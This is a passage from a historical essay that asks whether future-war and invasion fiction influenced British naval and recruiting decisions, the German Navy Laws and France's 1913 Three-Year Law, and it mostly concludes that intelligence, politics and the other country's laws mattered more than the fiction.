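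Even so, the Territorial Force kept most of the gain for some time. *London TF strengths 1909-10 from TF Assoc minutes* (Fair, 2004) shows that few of the County of London's units grew between July 1909 and July 1910. In July 1910, an MP's question put the whole force about 38,000 men short (Hansard, 1910). Yet Hansard's *Territorial Force* shows that the force was as strong in July 1912 as in the summer of 1909, and then lost 20,000 men in a year. Men who had signed on for four years in early 1909 could leave in early 1913, which may explain part of that fall.

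Melby (2022), in *Rethinking British Militarism before the First World War*, is uncertain whether the play increased recruiting. He also argues that historians have overstated how militaristic and afraid of invasion Edwardian Britain was, since audiences mocked the play and drew contradictory lessons from it. His doubts about recruiting seem right about the play alone. Recruitment figures are a poor guide to public fear in any case, because they don't distinguish men who enlisted because they feared the Germans from those who enlisted because their friends were joining or their employers had offered them three weeks at camp.

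In 1871 the Volunteers had shrunk despite *The Battle of Dorking*. Du Maurier's audience, however, had a sergeant waiting in the foyer, a newspaper printing appeals, and employers removing one of the main obstacles to joining. The play probably helped most by drawing attention to a campaign that made joining easy. In September the National Service League sponsored *A Nation in Arms* to counter the Territorials' success and promote compulsory training. It had a similar plot but lacked those advantages, and it attracted far less interest.

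The League had reason to worry, because du Maurier's play helped the voluntary system that he had set out to discredit. Haldane told MPs that the country had never been nearer to thinking seriously about compulsion, and that the new recruits had built "a bulwark" against it.

### Four ships, six or eight

The government had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908, but Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty, wanted six for 1909. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill, then at the Board of Trade, led the ministers who thought four were enough. McKenna was an unlikely man to ask for more, since he had been a strict economiser at the Treasury and Asquith had sent him to the Admiralty largely to resist the admirals.

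Reports about German shipyards changed McKenna's mind. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces them through the Admiralty's files. Until about 1905 the Admiralty assumed that Britain could safely wait for a rival to lay down more ships, because British yards could start later and still finish first. Successive naval attachés in Berlin undermined that assumption by reporting that German yards could build many large hulls at once, and that Krupp, which made the German navy's heavy guns, was expanding its works at Essen. The guns mattered more than the hulls because a dreadnought's turrets took longer to build than the ship. In July 1908 Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year. An Admiralty assessment two months earlier had put the British maximum at six.

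A sign that Germany meant to use its capacity to build quickly came on 13 October, when the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the government had already assigned two battleships that it was not due to order until the following April. Captain Herbert Heath, the new attaché, confirmed the story and found that shipbuilders were collecting materials. In late February, Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a director of the arms firm Vickers, visited the Schichau yard at Danzig. The yard turned him away, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

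If ships begun early were also finished early, the German fleet would grow much faster than the published programme allowed.

| German dreadnoughts in spring 1912 | Number |
|---|---|
| Expected from the published programme | 13 |
| Feared after the reports of early orders | 17 |
| Thought possible if Germany repeated this in 1909 | 21 |
| Actually completed | 10 |

Britain expected to have eighteen by then. On 15 January the Sea Lords, the navy's professional chiefs, signed a joint statement that the German acceleration was real. They made it known that they would all resign if ministers ignored them. McKenna also threatened to resign, and raised his demand to eight.

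The Cabinet agreed on a face-saving compromise to start four ships at once and four more if they proved necessary. When the estimates came out in mid-March, the Conservative opposition and much of the press rejected the condition with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". On 20 March The Spectator (1909) urged the government to use all available shipbuilding resources immediately, and promised to avoid party recriminations. The government eventually ordered all eight.

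### Mulliner and the mistaken forecast

Lloyd George dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". H. H. Mulliner, a former manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, seemed to fit that description when he wrote to *The Times* in August, revealing that he had warned the government about Krupp in 1906. The firm made naval guns and would have gained from a larger programme, so people who already distrusted the arms makers had an obvious explanation for the scare. The row over his letters continued into the election of January 1910.

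Seligmann shows that Mulliner mattered much less than he claimed. The Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905. When Mulliner's first warning arrived, Captain Henry Jackson, the officer in charge of naval construction, asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Slade noted in 1908 that Mulliner's latest news merely confirmed what the attachés had been reporting.

Dawson's firm, Vickers, built warships and had as much to gain as Mulliner's, yet the Admiralty trusted him, presumably because he had been a naval officer. Seligmann accepts that trust rather readily. But Heath had reported the early orders months before Dawson went to Danzig, and at the end of March Admiral Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised contracts for two ships in the autumn. He said he had promised them early to get a better price, that the yards would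 receive no money until the Reichstag had voted it, and that he expected delivery at the normal time.

Tirpitz was right about delivery, and neither ship entered service early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, whereas Slade had allowed 30 to 36. British officers had toured Germany's excellent workshops but knew little about the German navy's cumbersome way of ordering ships, or about the armour-makers' monopoly, which delayed the delivery of armour plates.

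The Admiralty may also have had the innocent explanation from the start. Commander Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor, later wrote that he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships slightly early to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. A letter that Admiral Fisher wrote to McKenna ten days after their meeting supports his recollection, repeating the point almost word for word. The Admiralty preferred a worse interpretation, partly because Tirpitz had previously denied ordering anything ahead of schedule.

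Some historians have suspected that the admirals did not believe their own warnings. Nicholas Lambert, for example, has argued that the Admiralty exploited public fears of Germany to get money. Seligmann's best evidence against this is a handbook that naval intelligence printed for internal use in 1913, long after the Admiralty had secured the money. It still treated the early contracts as fact. The Admiralty was sincere, and right about those contracts, but it was wrong about the number of ships, which was what had frightened people.

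### What each owed to fiction

The play came too late to inspire the navy's demands. In September 1908, Vice-Admiral Sir William May had promised Fisher the Sea Lords' support for a large programme, and their joint statement came twelve days before the play opened. The press had begun calling for more ships even earlier. Stead's *The British Navy*, a *Daily Mail* article that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in May 1908, called for two new dreadnoughts for every German one. Stead had run the navy campaign of 1884, and he campaigned again without the help of invasion fiction.

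Stead's argument also conflicted with du Maurier's, since Stead wanted ships partly because a weak navy would strengthen the case for conscription. But frightened people are not always consistent, and the play may well have made some of them more willing to demand eight ships in March.

If fiction had any part in the naval decision, it was probably through public pressure for the last four of the eight ships. The intelligence explains why McKenna asked for six ships and why reluctant colleagues gave way. It explains less well why the government ordered eight without waiting to see whether the last four were necessary. Public pressure must have made those four harder to drop, but it came from newspapers and a party that could quote McKenna's own alarming numbers. In the papers Seligmann uses, officers and ministers discuss building slips, gun mountings and nickel. He was looking for intelligence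 reports, so he might have passed over a remark about a play, but it is hard to see what a play could have added to the Admiralty's case.

The contrast between the two events is fairly strong, though the evidence is firmer for the ships than for the recruits. Dated documents account for most of the decision to build the ships without any influence from fiction. Recruitment rose suddenly and sharply, and there is an obvious way the play could have contributed, but at least three other causes were operating in the same weeks. Enlisting was also a much smaller commitment, since a man had only to sign up and give some of his spare time until his engagement ended, whereas eight dreadnoughts needed the agreement of a divided Cabinet and a Chancellor who had to find the money.

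## Germany: future-war novels, the Navy League and the Navy Laws

The German shipbuilding that alarmed the British Cabinet in 1909 followed a programme fixed by law. Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of the Imperial Navy Office in 1897 and got two Navy Laws through the Reichstag, the elected German parliament, in 1898 and 1900. He won amendments in 1906, 1908 and 1912. Germany had an official press campaign for the fleet, a Navy League with more than a million members, and a best-selling novel about a naval war with Britain. But most German future-war novels appeared after both laws had passed, so they could have influenced only the amendments.

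### How Tirpitz got his laws

Kaiser Wilhelm II had wanted a large fleet for years, but the Reichstag had to vote the money and kept refusing. Tirpitz's predecessor presented his bills badly, and the Kaiser kept interfering. In August 1897 the diplomat Philipp zu Eulenburg, a close friend, warned Wilhelm that the public would see the next bill as paying for one of His Majesty's sports, and advised him to keep quiet and leave the argument to experts. The Kaiser promised to use his beak only for eating, drinking and smoking, according to *Die Ära Tirpitz 1897–1914*, a chapter on how Tirpitz won support.

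Tirpitz asked for whole squadrons instead of single ships. His first law set out construction from 1898 to 1903 and provided for the regular replacement of old ships, so the Reichstag could no longer easily cut the programme each year. In return, he was supposed to avoid sudden new demands. The sociologist Max Weber said that the bill asked for so little that it embarrassed its opponents.

The first law provided for 19 battleships, 8 coastal defence ships and 42 cruisers, and the second raised the number of battleships to 38, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) describes both laws as part of an expansion aimed at Britain and intended to make Germany a world power. The 1906 amendment added six large cruisers and brought dreadnoughts into the programme, at a rate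 of three large ships a year. The 1908 amendment raised the rate to four, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*. Under the 1912 amendment, the plan ran to 1917 and called for about sixty ships.

Tirpitz gave deputies simple tables showing how the fleet would be organised, and from 1902 his officers took them on tours of the naval stations. He left out the Social Democrats until their election successes of 1912. He wanted deputies to see a calm expert with a fixed plan, so he had little use for excitable supporters who said the plan was too small.

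### The press bureau

The Navy Office set up a News Office in the summer of 1897. In August, the Kaiser boasted that it was supplying material, directly or through intermediaries, to between 1,000 and 1,500 newspapers. University professors wrote articles and gave lectures in favour of the fleet.

The News Office also tried to stop naval officers from disagreeing in public. In 1899 Tirpitz persuaded the Kaiser to forbid Curt von Maltzahn, who taught at the naval academy, to publish a book arguing that cruiser warfare should supplement the battle fleet. From then on, naval officers had to submit anything they wrote about the navy to the News Office first. Karl Galster, a vice-admiral who had retired in 1907, publicly argued for more submarines. After the Navy Office worked to isolate him, he stopped, probably because his two sons were still serving.

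August von Heeringen, who ran the News Office, reviewed its work in a memorandum of 24 September 1900, a few months after the second law passed. The memorandum, published in English as *The German Naval Office and Public Opinion*, lists newspaper articles, scholarly books, slide lectures, free photographs and support for patriotic associations. Heeringen had learned from advertising that people had to see the same thing repeatedly. The larger Berlin papers sometimes refused his articles, so he wanted to cultivate the small provincial press. He thought he had won over most educated people but admitted that the masses had not yet embraced the idea of a fleet.

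Heeringen also suggested that "a sensational novel or play" for adults would be "exceedingly useful", but regretted that modern German history offered so little material for one. This is strong evidence that fiction did not produce the founding laws. He was the official responsible for publicity, and in describing everything that had worked, he mentioned a popular novel only as something he would like to have.

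A few stories did exist. In Karl Eisenhart's *Die Abrechnung mit England* ("The Reckoning with England"), published in 1900, fast German cruisers leave the North Sea ports to destroy British commerce. But Clarke found German writers conspicuously absent from earlier naval fiction. He attributes this to Germany having no fleet-building programme for them to write about before 1898. If he is right, the programme gave rise to the stories.

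### The Navy League

Heeringen worried that the Navy League would go its own way. The League was founded in 1898, after the first Navy Law passed. Diziol, in *Deutsche, werdet Mitglieder des Vaterlandes!*, the first full study of the League, traces its foundation to middlemen acting for the Navy Office and for Krupp. Heavy industry was strongly represented in the leadership, and the Kaiser's brother Heinrich was patron. The Navy Office wanted to keep unwelcome groups from forming and to have an organisation that could suggest broad popular support whenever a new bill came up. The Office preferred to keep its direction of the League secret.

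After the second law passed, the League had no obvious purpose. From 1902 several of its leaders turned it into a mass organisation with strong regional branches, and between 1904 and 1908 some of them demanded more ships than Tirpitz was asking for. In January 1908 the League's magazine, which printed about 375,000 copies, said that Tirpitz's latest bill had caused "great disappointment" among patriots. The magazine also quoted the Kaiser's words about Germany's bitter need for a strong fleet.

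The League's demands threatened Tirpitz's reputation as the expert who knew exactly what Germany needed. He secretly worked with Ludwig von Würtzburg, the head of the Bavarian branch, who thought the League should support the Navy Office and let it decide what to demand. The Kaiser and Prince Heinrich wavered between the two sides, and in 1906 Tirpitz had to threaten resignation to win back the Kaiser's support. Tirpitz forced the radical leaders out in January 1908. Their successor, Admiral Hans von Koester, kept the League in line with official policy without losing its mass membership.

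### The novels and their dates

| Year | Navy Laws | Future-war stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | First law | |
| 1900 | Second law | Eisenhart, *Die Abrechnung mit England* |
| 1904 | | Niemann, *Der Weltkrieg* |
| 1905 | | *Sink, Burn, Destroy*; "Seestern", *1906* |
| 1906 | First amendment | Several imitations of "Seestern" |
| 1907 | | Bleibtreu, *Die "Offensiv-Invasion" gegen England* |
| 1908 | Second amendment | |
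| 1909 | | Bernstorff, *Deutschlands Flotte im Kampf* |
| 1912 | Third amendment | |

August Niemann published *Der Weltkrieg: Deutsche Träume* ("The World War: German Dreams") in 1904. In the novel, France, Germany and Russia join forces and defeat Britain in India and at home (SF Encyclopedia, *Niemann, August*). In the preface, reprinted in the online edition of *The Coming Conquest of England* (1904), Niemann recalls a British colonel in Calcutta who had watched the Russians come closer to India with each of his postings. The plot depends on Germany allying with France and Russia, its two most likely enemies on land, an alliance that Tirpitz's programme did not assume.

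The later stories disagree about who would strike first. The anonymous *Sink, Burn, Destroy* has a subtitle meaning "The Blow against Germany", but in the summary in The Riddle of the Sands' *‘Sink, Burn, Destroy’* the Germans attack the British navy first, and the United States steps in to save Britain. Karl Bleibtreu's 1907 book explains how a German fleet could surprise the British, but The Riddle of the Sands' *Die ‘Offensiv-lnvasion ‘ gegen England* also quotes his warning that any European war would benefit only the other continents. In the naval officer Hans von Bernstorff's story, an overpowering enemy forces war on Germany but loses the final battle off Heligoland. The enemy is unnamed but, according to The Riddle of the Sands' *Deutschlands Flotte im Kampf*, certainly England.

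### "Seestern" and the Navy Office

The biggest success was *1906: Der Zusammenbruch der alten Welt* ("The Collapse of the Old World"), published in November 1905 under the name "Seestern". A clash in Samoa sets off a war between Germany and Britain, and most of western Europe joins in. The Germans win on land but lose their whole fleet at sea, where the British and French suffer so much damage that they cannot go on. Risings in the colonies then force everyone to make peace, with their economies exhausted and their empires broken up.

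Noack (2016), in *Von Papierkriegern und Phantasiestrategen*, finds two lessons in the book by "Seestern", that Germany needs a stronger navy and that Europe must avoid a great war. "Seestern" was the pseudonym of Ferdinand Grautoff, the editor of a Leipzig newspaper, who had no extensive military knowledge and had written the book in a few weeks. Reviewers nevertheless took him for a naval expert. The chairman of the nationalist Pan-German League revealed his name at a Navy League meeting.

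The novel sold over 100,000 copies in its first year, and Grautoff kept more than 120 German-language reviews. Both Pan-German nationalists and Otto Umfrid, the deputy chairman of the German Peace Society, praised it. Umfrid joked that nationalists liked its war because it sparkled like a firework display, and friends of peace because the devil came for both sides at the end. The sales figures therefore don't measure how many readers wanted more ships.

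Heeringen had wished for a sensational novel like this five years earlier, but the Navy Office refused to support it. Another writer, Victor Laverrenz, arranged for the office to get a copy before publication. Karl Boy-Ed of the News Office found it too fantastic, illogical and hastily written, and thought it would convince only the young and the simple-minded. Tirpitz called its publication "highly inopportune".

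Tirpitz had no objection in principle to future-war stories. In 1902 he ordered a brochure about a future war between Germany and Britain, which one of his officers, Carl Hollweg, drafted. He meant to use it during a foreign crisis to win public support for his policy. Noack finds strong similarities between this draft and Grautoff's novel *1906*. King Edward VII was among those who suspected that the German navy had commissioned the novel, but Noack thinks it more likely that details of the brochure had leaked from one of the government offices that knew about it. On his reading, official propaganda shaped a novel that officials later disowned.

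By late 1905 there was already more public enthusiasm for naval expansion than Tirpitz wanted. A growing number of people complained that the 1906 amendment, which the Navy Office was then preparing, did not go far enough. Even if Grautoff's novel added to that pressure, the amendment shows little sign of it. History of War calls the result something of a defeat for Tirpitz, who had to accept six heavy cruisers instead of the six battleships he wanted. Some influence on the 1908 amendment is harder to rule out, because books by Grautoff and his imitators had been on sale for two years by then. But the News Office and Tirpitz had both disapproved of the novel, and the League was pressing for more ships anyway.

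### The fear of a second Copenhagen

In 1807 the Royal Navy bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet to keep it out of Napoleon's hands. A century later many Germans feared that Britain would do the same to their unfinished navy. The historian Jonathan Steinberg named this fear in *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966).

German fear of a British attack was especially strong in the winter of 1904–05. Several British newspapers had suggested destroying the German fleet while it was still small, and the Admiralty was concentrating its ships in home waters. On Christmas Eve the German Chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that the newspaper articles and the ship movements had led many Germans to believe that England meant to attack. In February Arthur Lee, then a junior Admiralty minister, said in a speech that the navy would strike "before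 the other side had time even to read the papers" announcing war. The Kaiser replied, through the ambassador, that he would probably have to lay mines in the Elbe and increase his fleet.

The fear had some basis. In December 1904 Lord Selborne, the First Lord, told the Prime Minister that Admiral Fisher had proposed attacking the German fleet at Kiel, and that "he meant it". No plan for such an attack has turned up in the Admiralty's records, and Fisher may have been talking for effect. But German officials who heard the rumours had grounds for suspicion without the novels. Of the novels in the table, only Eisenhart's and Niemann's had appeared by then, and in both Germany is the attacker.

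Grautoff's novel responded to the next alarm. In October 1905 the Paris newspaper *Le Matin* claimed that Britain had been ready that summer to land 100,000 men in Schleswig-Holstein, on Germany's northern coast, if Germany and France went to war. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, had supposedly told his colleagues so. The articles caused outrage in Germany, and the General Staff cited them as the basis of a large war game. Grautoff's novel, in which war breaks out the following March, was on sale about a month after the articles appeared.

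The novels therefore repeated a fear that newspapers, speeches and loose talk among admirals had already created. They may have carried it to people who paid little attention to diplomacy. One of Grautoff's imitators called his book *Hamburg und Bremen in Gefahr* ("Hamburg and Bremen in Danger"), a title that must have mattered to readers in either port. The fear also lasted among people who were better informed than the novels' readers. According to Fisher, Prince Heinrich told him in 1908 that the German navy was afraid of another Copenhagen.

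### Borrowed by the other side

British publishers quickly saw the use of a German threat. Niemann's novel appeared in English the same year as in German, under the title *The Coming Conquest of England*. The new title made the story sound like a plan, though his subtitle had called it German dreams. That December Papers Past's *World's War Predicted*, a report in a New Zealand newspaper, described him as a captain in the German army who "freely predicts" a war between England and the three powers. A warning that seemed to come from the enemy was much more useful to a British navalist than another from an Englishman.

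The English version of Grautoff's *Der Zusammenbruch der alten Welt* appeared in 1907 as *Armageddon 190–*, with an introduction by Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle. Fremantle found the book refreshing after so many British stories about British failings. He wrote that Grautoff showed Britain scheming to force war on an innocent Germany, but gave the Royal Navy full credit for its readiness and efficiency. He also noted Grautoff's complaint that Germany relied on smaller ships with weaker guns. British navalists could cite the book as a sign of German ambition, but readers who believed its praise of the Royal Navy had less reason to panic.

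The translator, G. Herring, drew a milder conclusion. He said that a thoughtful German plainly regarded a European war "with genuine horror", and that a peaceful spirit seemed to have spread in Germany since the book came out. He added that the Germans had also worked harder to strengthen their fleet in that time, but he did not claim that the novel had caused either change.

The German reaction to British stories is harder to judge. Clarke reports that Le Queux's tale of 1894 attracted attention in Germany and that *The Invasion of 1910* was translated into 27 languages, but translations are weak evidence of how readers reacted. The uproar in the Leipzig court when Brandon mentioned *The Riddle of the Sands* suggests that people there knew what sort of book it was. When Bülow complained about British hostility in 1904, however, he blamed journalists. A German campaigner who wanted to prove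 that Britain was dangerous could quote a minister or a newspaper calling for an attack, which was better evidence than a story in which Britain was the victim.

British writers imagined Germans landing in Essex, and German writers imagined the Royal Navy off Hamburg, so campaigners in each country could point to the other's preparations as proof. Most of the evidence for actual borrowing is of British borrowing from Germany, and it concerns publishers and an admiral's introduction more than government decisions.

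### Did the leagues lead or follow?

Historians disagree about how far Tirpitz created the enthusiasm he relied on. Volker Berghahn emphasised a common belief of the time that civilians should look up to military experts. *Die Ära Tirpitz* calls this too simple, since the same Reichstag had turned down earlier naval bills and Tirpitz had to earn its trust. It also rejects the idea that he and Bülow simply manipulated the public. In its account, officials founded the Navy League, but middle-class nationalists increasingly mobilised themselves and took it in directions the Navy Office disliked. The 1914-1918-online article also stresses the support of educated middle-class Germans and of a broad section of the political nation.

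Diziol sees the League's main role as bringing the fleet into everyday middle-class life, more than producing its own building programmes. The dates support him. The League was founded after the first law passed, and during the campaign for the second it was still largely doing what the Navy Office wanted. When its radicals tried to lead, Tirpitz removed them. They may still have helped him by making his own demands look moderate, though he evidently thought they did more harm than good.

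Publicity may have limited the navy's choices in another way. In a private letter of 1909, Galster wrote that after so much propaganda the German people would be disappointed if the fleet avoided battle. An admiral might therefore seek battle even if it did not help to win the war. Galster was only warning of a danger, but officials who spend years raising expectations may well find it hard to ignore them later.

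The Army League, founded in January 1912, pressed the government from outside. Its founder, the retired general August Keim, had been one of the Navy League radicals whom Tirpitz drove out in 1908. By the time the Army League issued its first appeal, *The Nationalists Mobilize on Behalf of the Army* (1912), 700 people had registered to join. According to BooksDirect's description of Marilyn Shevin Coetzee's history, *The German Army League*, the League led the campaign for army expansion in 1912 and 1913 by playing on fears of defeat and socialism.

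The League was too new to deserve much credit for the army increase of 1912, which the government had begun to prepare after the Agadir crisis of 1911. It is more likely to have influenced the law of 1913, which added well over 100,000 men to the peacetime army. But by then the Balkan wars had weakened the position of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and the General Staff was demanding more men for its own reasons. The increase was so expensive that the government had to tax wealth directly, which the Conservatives had long resisted, and the Socialists in the Reichstag voted for the tax.

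## France: Captain Danrit's novels and the army laws

France responded to the German army law of 1913 by keeping its own conscripts in uniform for three years instead of two. Émile Driant, a member of the Chamber of Deputies that passed the change, had been writing novels about a German attack for about twenty-five years under the name Captain Danrit. Because Driant could propose laws and vote on the army's size, France ought to be a likely place to find a novelist's ideas becoming law.

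### After the defeat

French writers had just lived through a real invasion, whereas Chesney had to invent his. France had lost Alsace and part of Lorraine and had to pay an enormous indemnity. Parliament made military service a general obligation in 1872, so France didn't need a campaign for compulsory service like the one Lord Roberts later led in Britain.

French stories about Germany were therefore mostly about future wars that France wins. Clarke writes that the French saw a war to recover the lost provinces as "no more than patriotic duty". Édouard Dangin published *La Bataille de Berlin en 1875* ("The Battle of Berlin in 1875") in 1871, the year of France's defeat. Two more stories of war with Germany appeared in 1876 and 1877, and many others followed.

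It is harder to see how such stories could have increased the army's budget. The British tales often show a neglected army losing, which gives readers a reason to demand a stronger one. If the French army beats the Germans with the men and guns it already has, readers have no obvious reason to pay for more. Stories of revenge may have made young men more willing to accept the military service they already owed, but that would not show in a law or a budget.

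The cartoonist Albert Robida was one of the few who treated the next war as a joke. His *La Guerre au vingtième siècle* ("War in the Twentieth Century") appeared in his own magazine in 1883 and, much revised, as an album in 1887. It is set in 1945, and its hero, Fabius Molinas of Toulouse, rises rapidly from air gunner to commander of a submarine called the *Potassium Cyanide*. Robida drew armoured fighting vehicles, bombers, and poison gas supplied by a Medical Assault Corps. He foresaw the weapons of 1914–18 better than most experts, but he wasn't urging the government to adopt them.

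### The career of Captain Danrit

Driant was an infantry officer who served under General Georges Boulanger, the war minister whose nationalist following later alarmed the Republic. He married Boulanger's youngest daughter in 1888 and began his first novel at about the same time. *La Guerre de demain* ("The War of Tomorrow"), published in instalments, opens with a sudden German attack on the French frontier forts. A captain who was a prisoner in Cologne after the last war makes his men swear to die with him rather than surrender. The story moves from a besieged fort to open country and then to balloons.

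Clarke credits Driant with some twelve future-war stories, more than any other writer before 1914. The French encyclopedist Pierre Versins counted 7,616 pages in seven of them. Some of the stories have little to do with French defence policy. In *L'Invasion noire* (1895–96), a sultan leads African Muslims against Europe, although Driant admitted in his dedication to Jules Verne that Europeans were then carving up Africa. Driant's modern publisher, an admirer interviewed in Theatrum Belli's *Émile DRIANT alias Capitaine DANRIT*, says France meets this threat by getting rid of its democratic institutions and handing power to a marshal descended from Joan of Arc's family.

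Driant planned the plot of one novel to make a case for more submarines. The novel, written with the popular novelist Frédéric Mauzens, was unfinished when war came in 1914. Driant's great-grandson, Jérôme Driant, published it with an introduction in *La Guerre Nouvelle* (2020). In the plot, a German convoy lands troops on the Cotentin peninsula in Normandy, near the naval port of Cherbourg. Driant wrote in his notes that the landing would help to bring out "what there is to do" for the western coasts, which was to build up the submarine flotillas. He argued that forts protected only the town they stood in, while submarines could protect the whole shore. He noted that Cherbourg was about to get a corps of 1,700 naval gunners and asked how many more submarines the Channel and the Atlantic would get.

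Driant worked out the military argument first, using press cuttings and naval journals, and added the characters afterwards. Mauzens once had to remind him that the hero's submarine, the heroine and her parents had dropped out of the story. Driant had been open about this method since *La Guerre de demain*, where he told readers he had written about love "to get the rest across".

This is better evidence of intention than we have for most invasion writers. Driant wanted his novels to change defence policy and chose his plots accordingly. The Cotentin story can't have changed anything before the war, since nobody published it. But it shows that the French sometimes wrote invasion-scare fiction in the British manner, with an enemy coming by sea and a list of recommended defence purchases.

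### The novelist as deputy

Driant's army career stalled, partly because of his father-in-law and partly because he was an outspoken Catholic. In 1904 it emerged that the war ministry had been using Freemasons to report on officers' religion and politics. Driant founded an anti-Masonic league, left the army at the end of 1905, and turned to journalism. His *Vers un nouveau Sedan* ("Towards a New Sedan", 1906) warned of another defeat like the one that had brought down Napoleon III in 1870. In 1910 the voters of Nancy, close to the German frontier, elected him to the Chamber, where he sat on the army committee.

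The closest match between Danrit's fiction and his work as a deputy is his 1912 bill on the promotion of army officers, the *Proposition de loi sur l'avancement des officiers*. His modern publisher says that officers denied the promotion they deserve appear repeatedly in the novels, so he had been writing about the subject for years before he proposed a law on it. But he had been denied promotion himself, which is enough to explain both the characters and the bill without supposing that the novels helped bring the bill about. Complaining about blocked careers in a novel is also different from proposing a way to end them.

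Driant's best-known success came during the war. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Les députés et la Grande Guerre*, parliament created the Croix de Guerre, a medal for bravery, on 2 April 1915 on the basis of his report. The fighting created the need for such a medal, and another deputy could have written the report.

Driant had less success on the subject he knew best, the defence of his own sector. In December 1915, when he was back in uniform and commanding two battalions near Verdun, he complained that Joseph Joffre, the commander-in-chief, was stripping the fortresses there of guns and men. The war minister supported him, but the guns did not come back. The Germans attacked on 21 February 1916 and Driant died the next day. If a deputy with a friendly minister could not get guns returned to a sector he was defending, it is hard to believe that his serials had much influence on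 the high command in peacetime.

### The Three-Year Law

The 1913 law is the one the novels are most likely to have influenced, because it dealt with the danger Danrit had written about most. Jérôme Driant points out that in the novels Germany always attacks France by surprise and without declaring war. On 8 July 1913 Joffre, then chief of the general staff, told the deputies that only a larger standing army could prevent a sudden German attack. According to Porte's *La loi des trois ans*, a short history on the French defence ministry's website, Joffre also promised stronger covering troops, the units that would hold the frontier while the rest of the army mobilised.

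The resemblance is real, but the dates do not favour the novels.

| Year | Length of service | Driant |
|---|---|---|
| 1872 | Five years | |
| 1889 | Three years | *La Guerre de demain* appearing |
| 1905 | Two years | Leaves the army |
| 1910 | | *L'Alerte*; elected deputy |
| 1913 | Three years | Sits in the Chamber |

Captain Danrit built his reputation on *La Guerre de demain*, which came out while conscripts were still serving three years or more, so it can't have been an argument for going back to three. Parliament cut service to two years in 1905, after he had been publishing stories of surprise attacks for more than fifteen years. If the novels could have pushed deputies towards a bigger standing army, they should have made that cut difficult.

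Between 1905 and 1913 the German threat became much more obvious. France and Germany quarrelled twice over Morocco, and Germany enlarged its army in 1912. Early in 1913 the French learned that the German government wanted a far larger increase. Germany's population was already much bigger than France's and growing faster, so France could keep up only by making each conscript serve longer.

The French general staff had the idea of three years' service before the German bill appeared. Porte notes that the *Revue Militaire Générale*, a journal under the staff's control, had been arguing for it since 1910. The German plans and the election in January 1913 of Raymond Poincaré, a firm supporter of the change, as President gave the staff its political opportunity. Joffre got the war minister's agreement and then, at the start of March, the unanimous support of the army's supreme council. The army's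 leaders had thus made up their minds before the Chamber began its debates in June. The Reichstag passed the German law at the end of that month.

Most of the Radicals, the large party of the centre-left, followed the former prime minister Joseph Caillaux in opposing the bill. They said that France would best preserve peace by avoiding ostentatious military spending, that businesses could not spare young men for another year, and that taxes would have to rise. The Socialists wanted a citizen army like Switzerland's, as their leader Jean Jaurès had proposed in a 1910 book. Supporters answered that France had to have nearly as many men under arms as Germany, and Louis Barthou, the new prime minister, called it a matter of life and death.

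Many deputies accepted that something had to be done but wanted less than Joffre did. One proposed thirty months of service, another proposed twenty-seven, and a third proposed a month's training every year for reservists. The Chamber rejected all of these and passed the bill on 19 July by 358 votes to 204. The Senate passed it on 5 August by 244 to 37. The Radicals split in both houses, and their party president abstained.

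Driant's one vote could not have mattered much in a majority of 154. His novels might have helped to win over a few undecided deputies, but those deputies also had a German law to consider and heard the chief of staff speak. Joffre did not need a serial to teach him about surprise attacks, because protecting mobilisation was a standing problem for any general staff with a land frontier. Driant had taught at Saint-Cyr, the army's officer school, in the 1890s, and he and Joffre probably sounded alike because they came from the same profession. Childers's remedies similarly resembled the Admiralty's because he had followed the same discussion.

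The public reaction to the law does not suggest that fiction had won the country over. Soldiers who had expected to go home protested openly in some garrisons. In February 1914 demonstrators at Argenteuil shouted "Two years!" so loudly that people could hardly hear the war minister's speech. Caillaux had promised to make the law the main issue of the next election, and that May the left gained seats, the Socialists especially. Voters also cared about other issues, including a proposed income tax, and by then several leading Radicals had accepted that the law must stay. The new government promised only to consider lightening the burden later. France had about 750,000 men under arms at home from the winter of 1913–14, but the law could not have taken full effect before 1915.

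### Fashoda and the navy

Britain was the other enemy in French fiction. *Plus d'Angleterre* ("No More England") appeared in 1887. In Georges Le Faure's *Mort aux Anglais!* ("Death to the English!"), from 1892, a French genius sets out to freeze the British into submission by reversing the Gulf Stream. French readers could enjoy the defeat of Britain, as the British had enjoyed their fears of a French landing, well before the two countries came close to war in 1898.

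In September 1898 a small French expedition at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, met a much larger force under British command. The French government backed down in November, partly because its navy was in no condition to fight. More anti-British stories followed, encouraged by French sympathy for the Boers in their war with Britain. On 10 March 1900 the magazine *Le Monde illustré* devoted a special issue to a war in which France and Russia destroy the British Empire, with a map showing how they divide it. The humorist Alphonse Allais went further than Le Faure, freezing the Channel ten feet deep so that the French could walk across.

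In December 1900 parliament passed a large naval programme, which included six battleships and many torpedo boats and submarines. The stories just mentioned came out before the vote, but they probably did not cause it. Ministers had learned from the crisis itself that they could not risk a war at sea, and Germany had passed its second Navy Law that June. Little of the fiction amounted to a case for battleships, either. The most sober example, *La Guerre avec l'Angleterre* (1900), was by an anonymous naval lieutenant. He thought Britain was the only enemy France could have at sea, but added that this was no reason to want a war.

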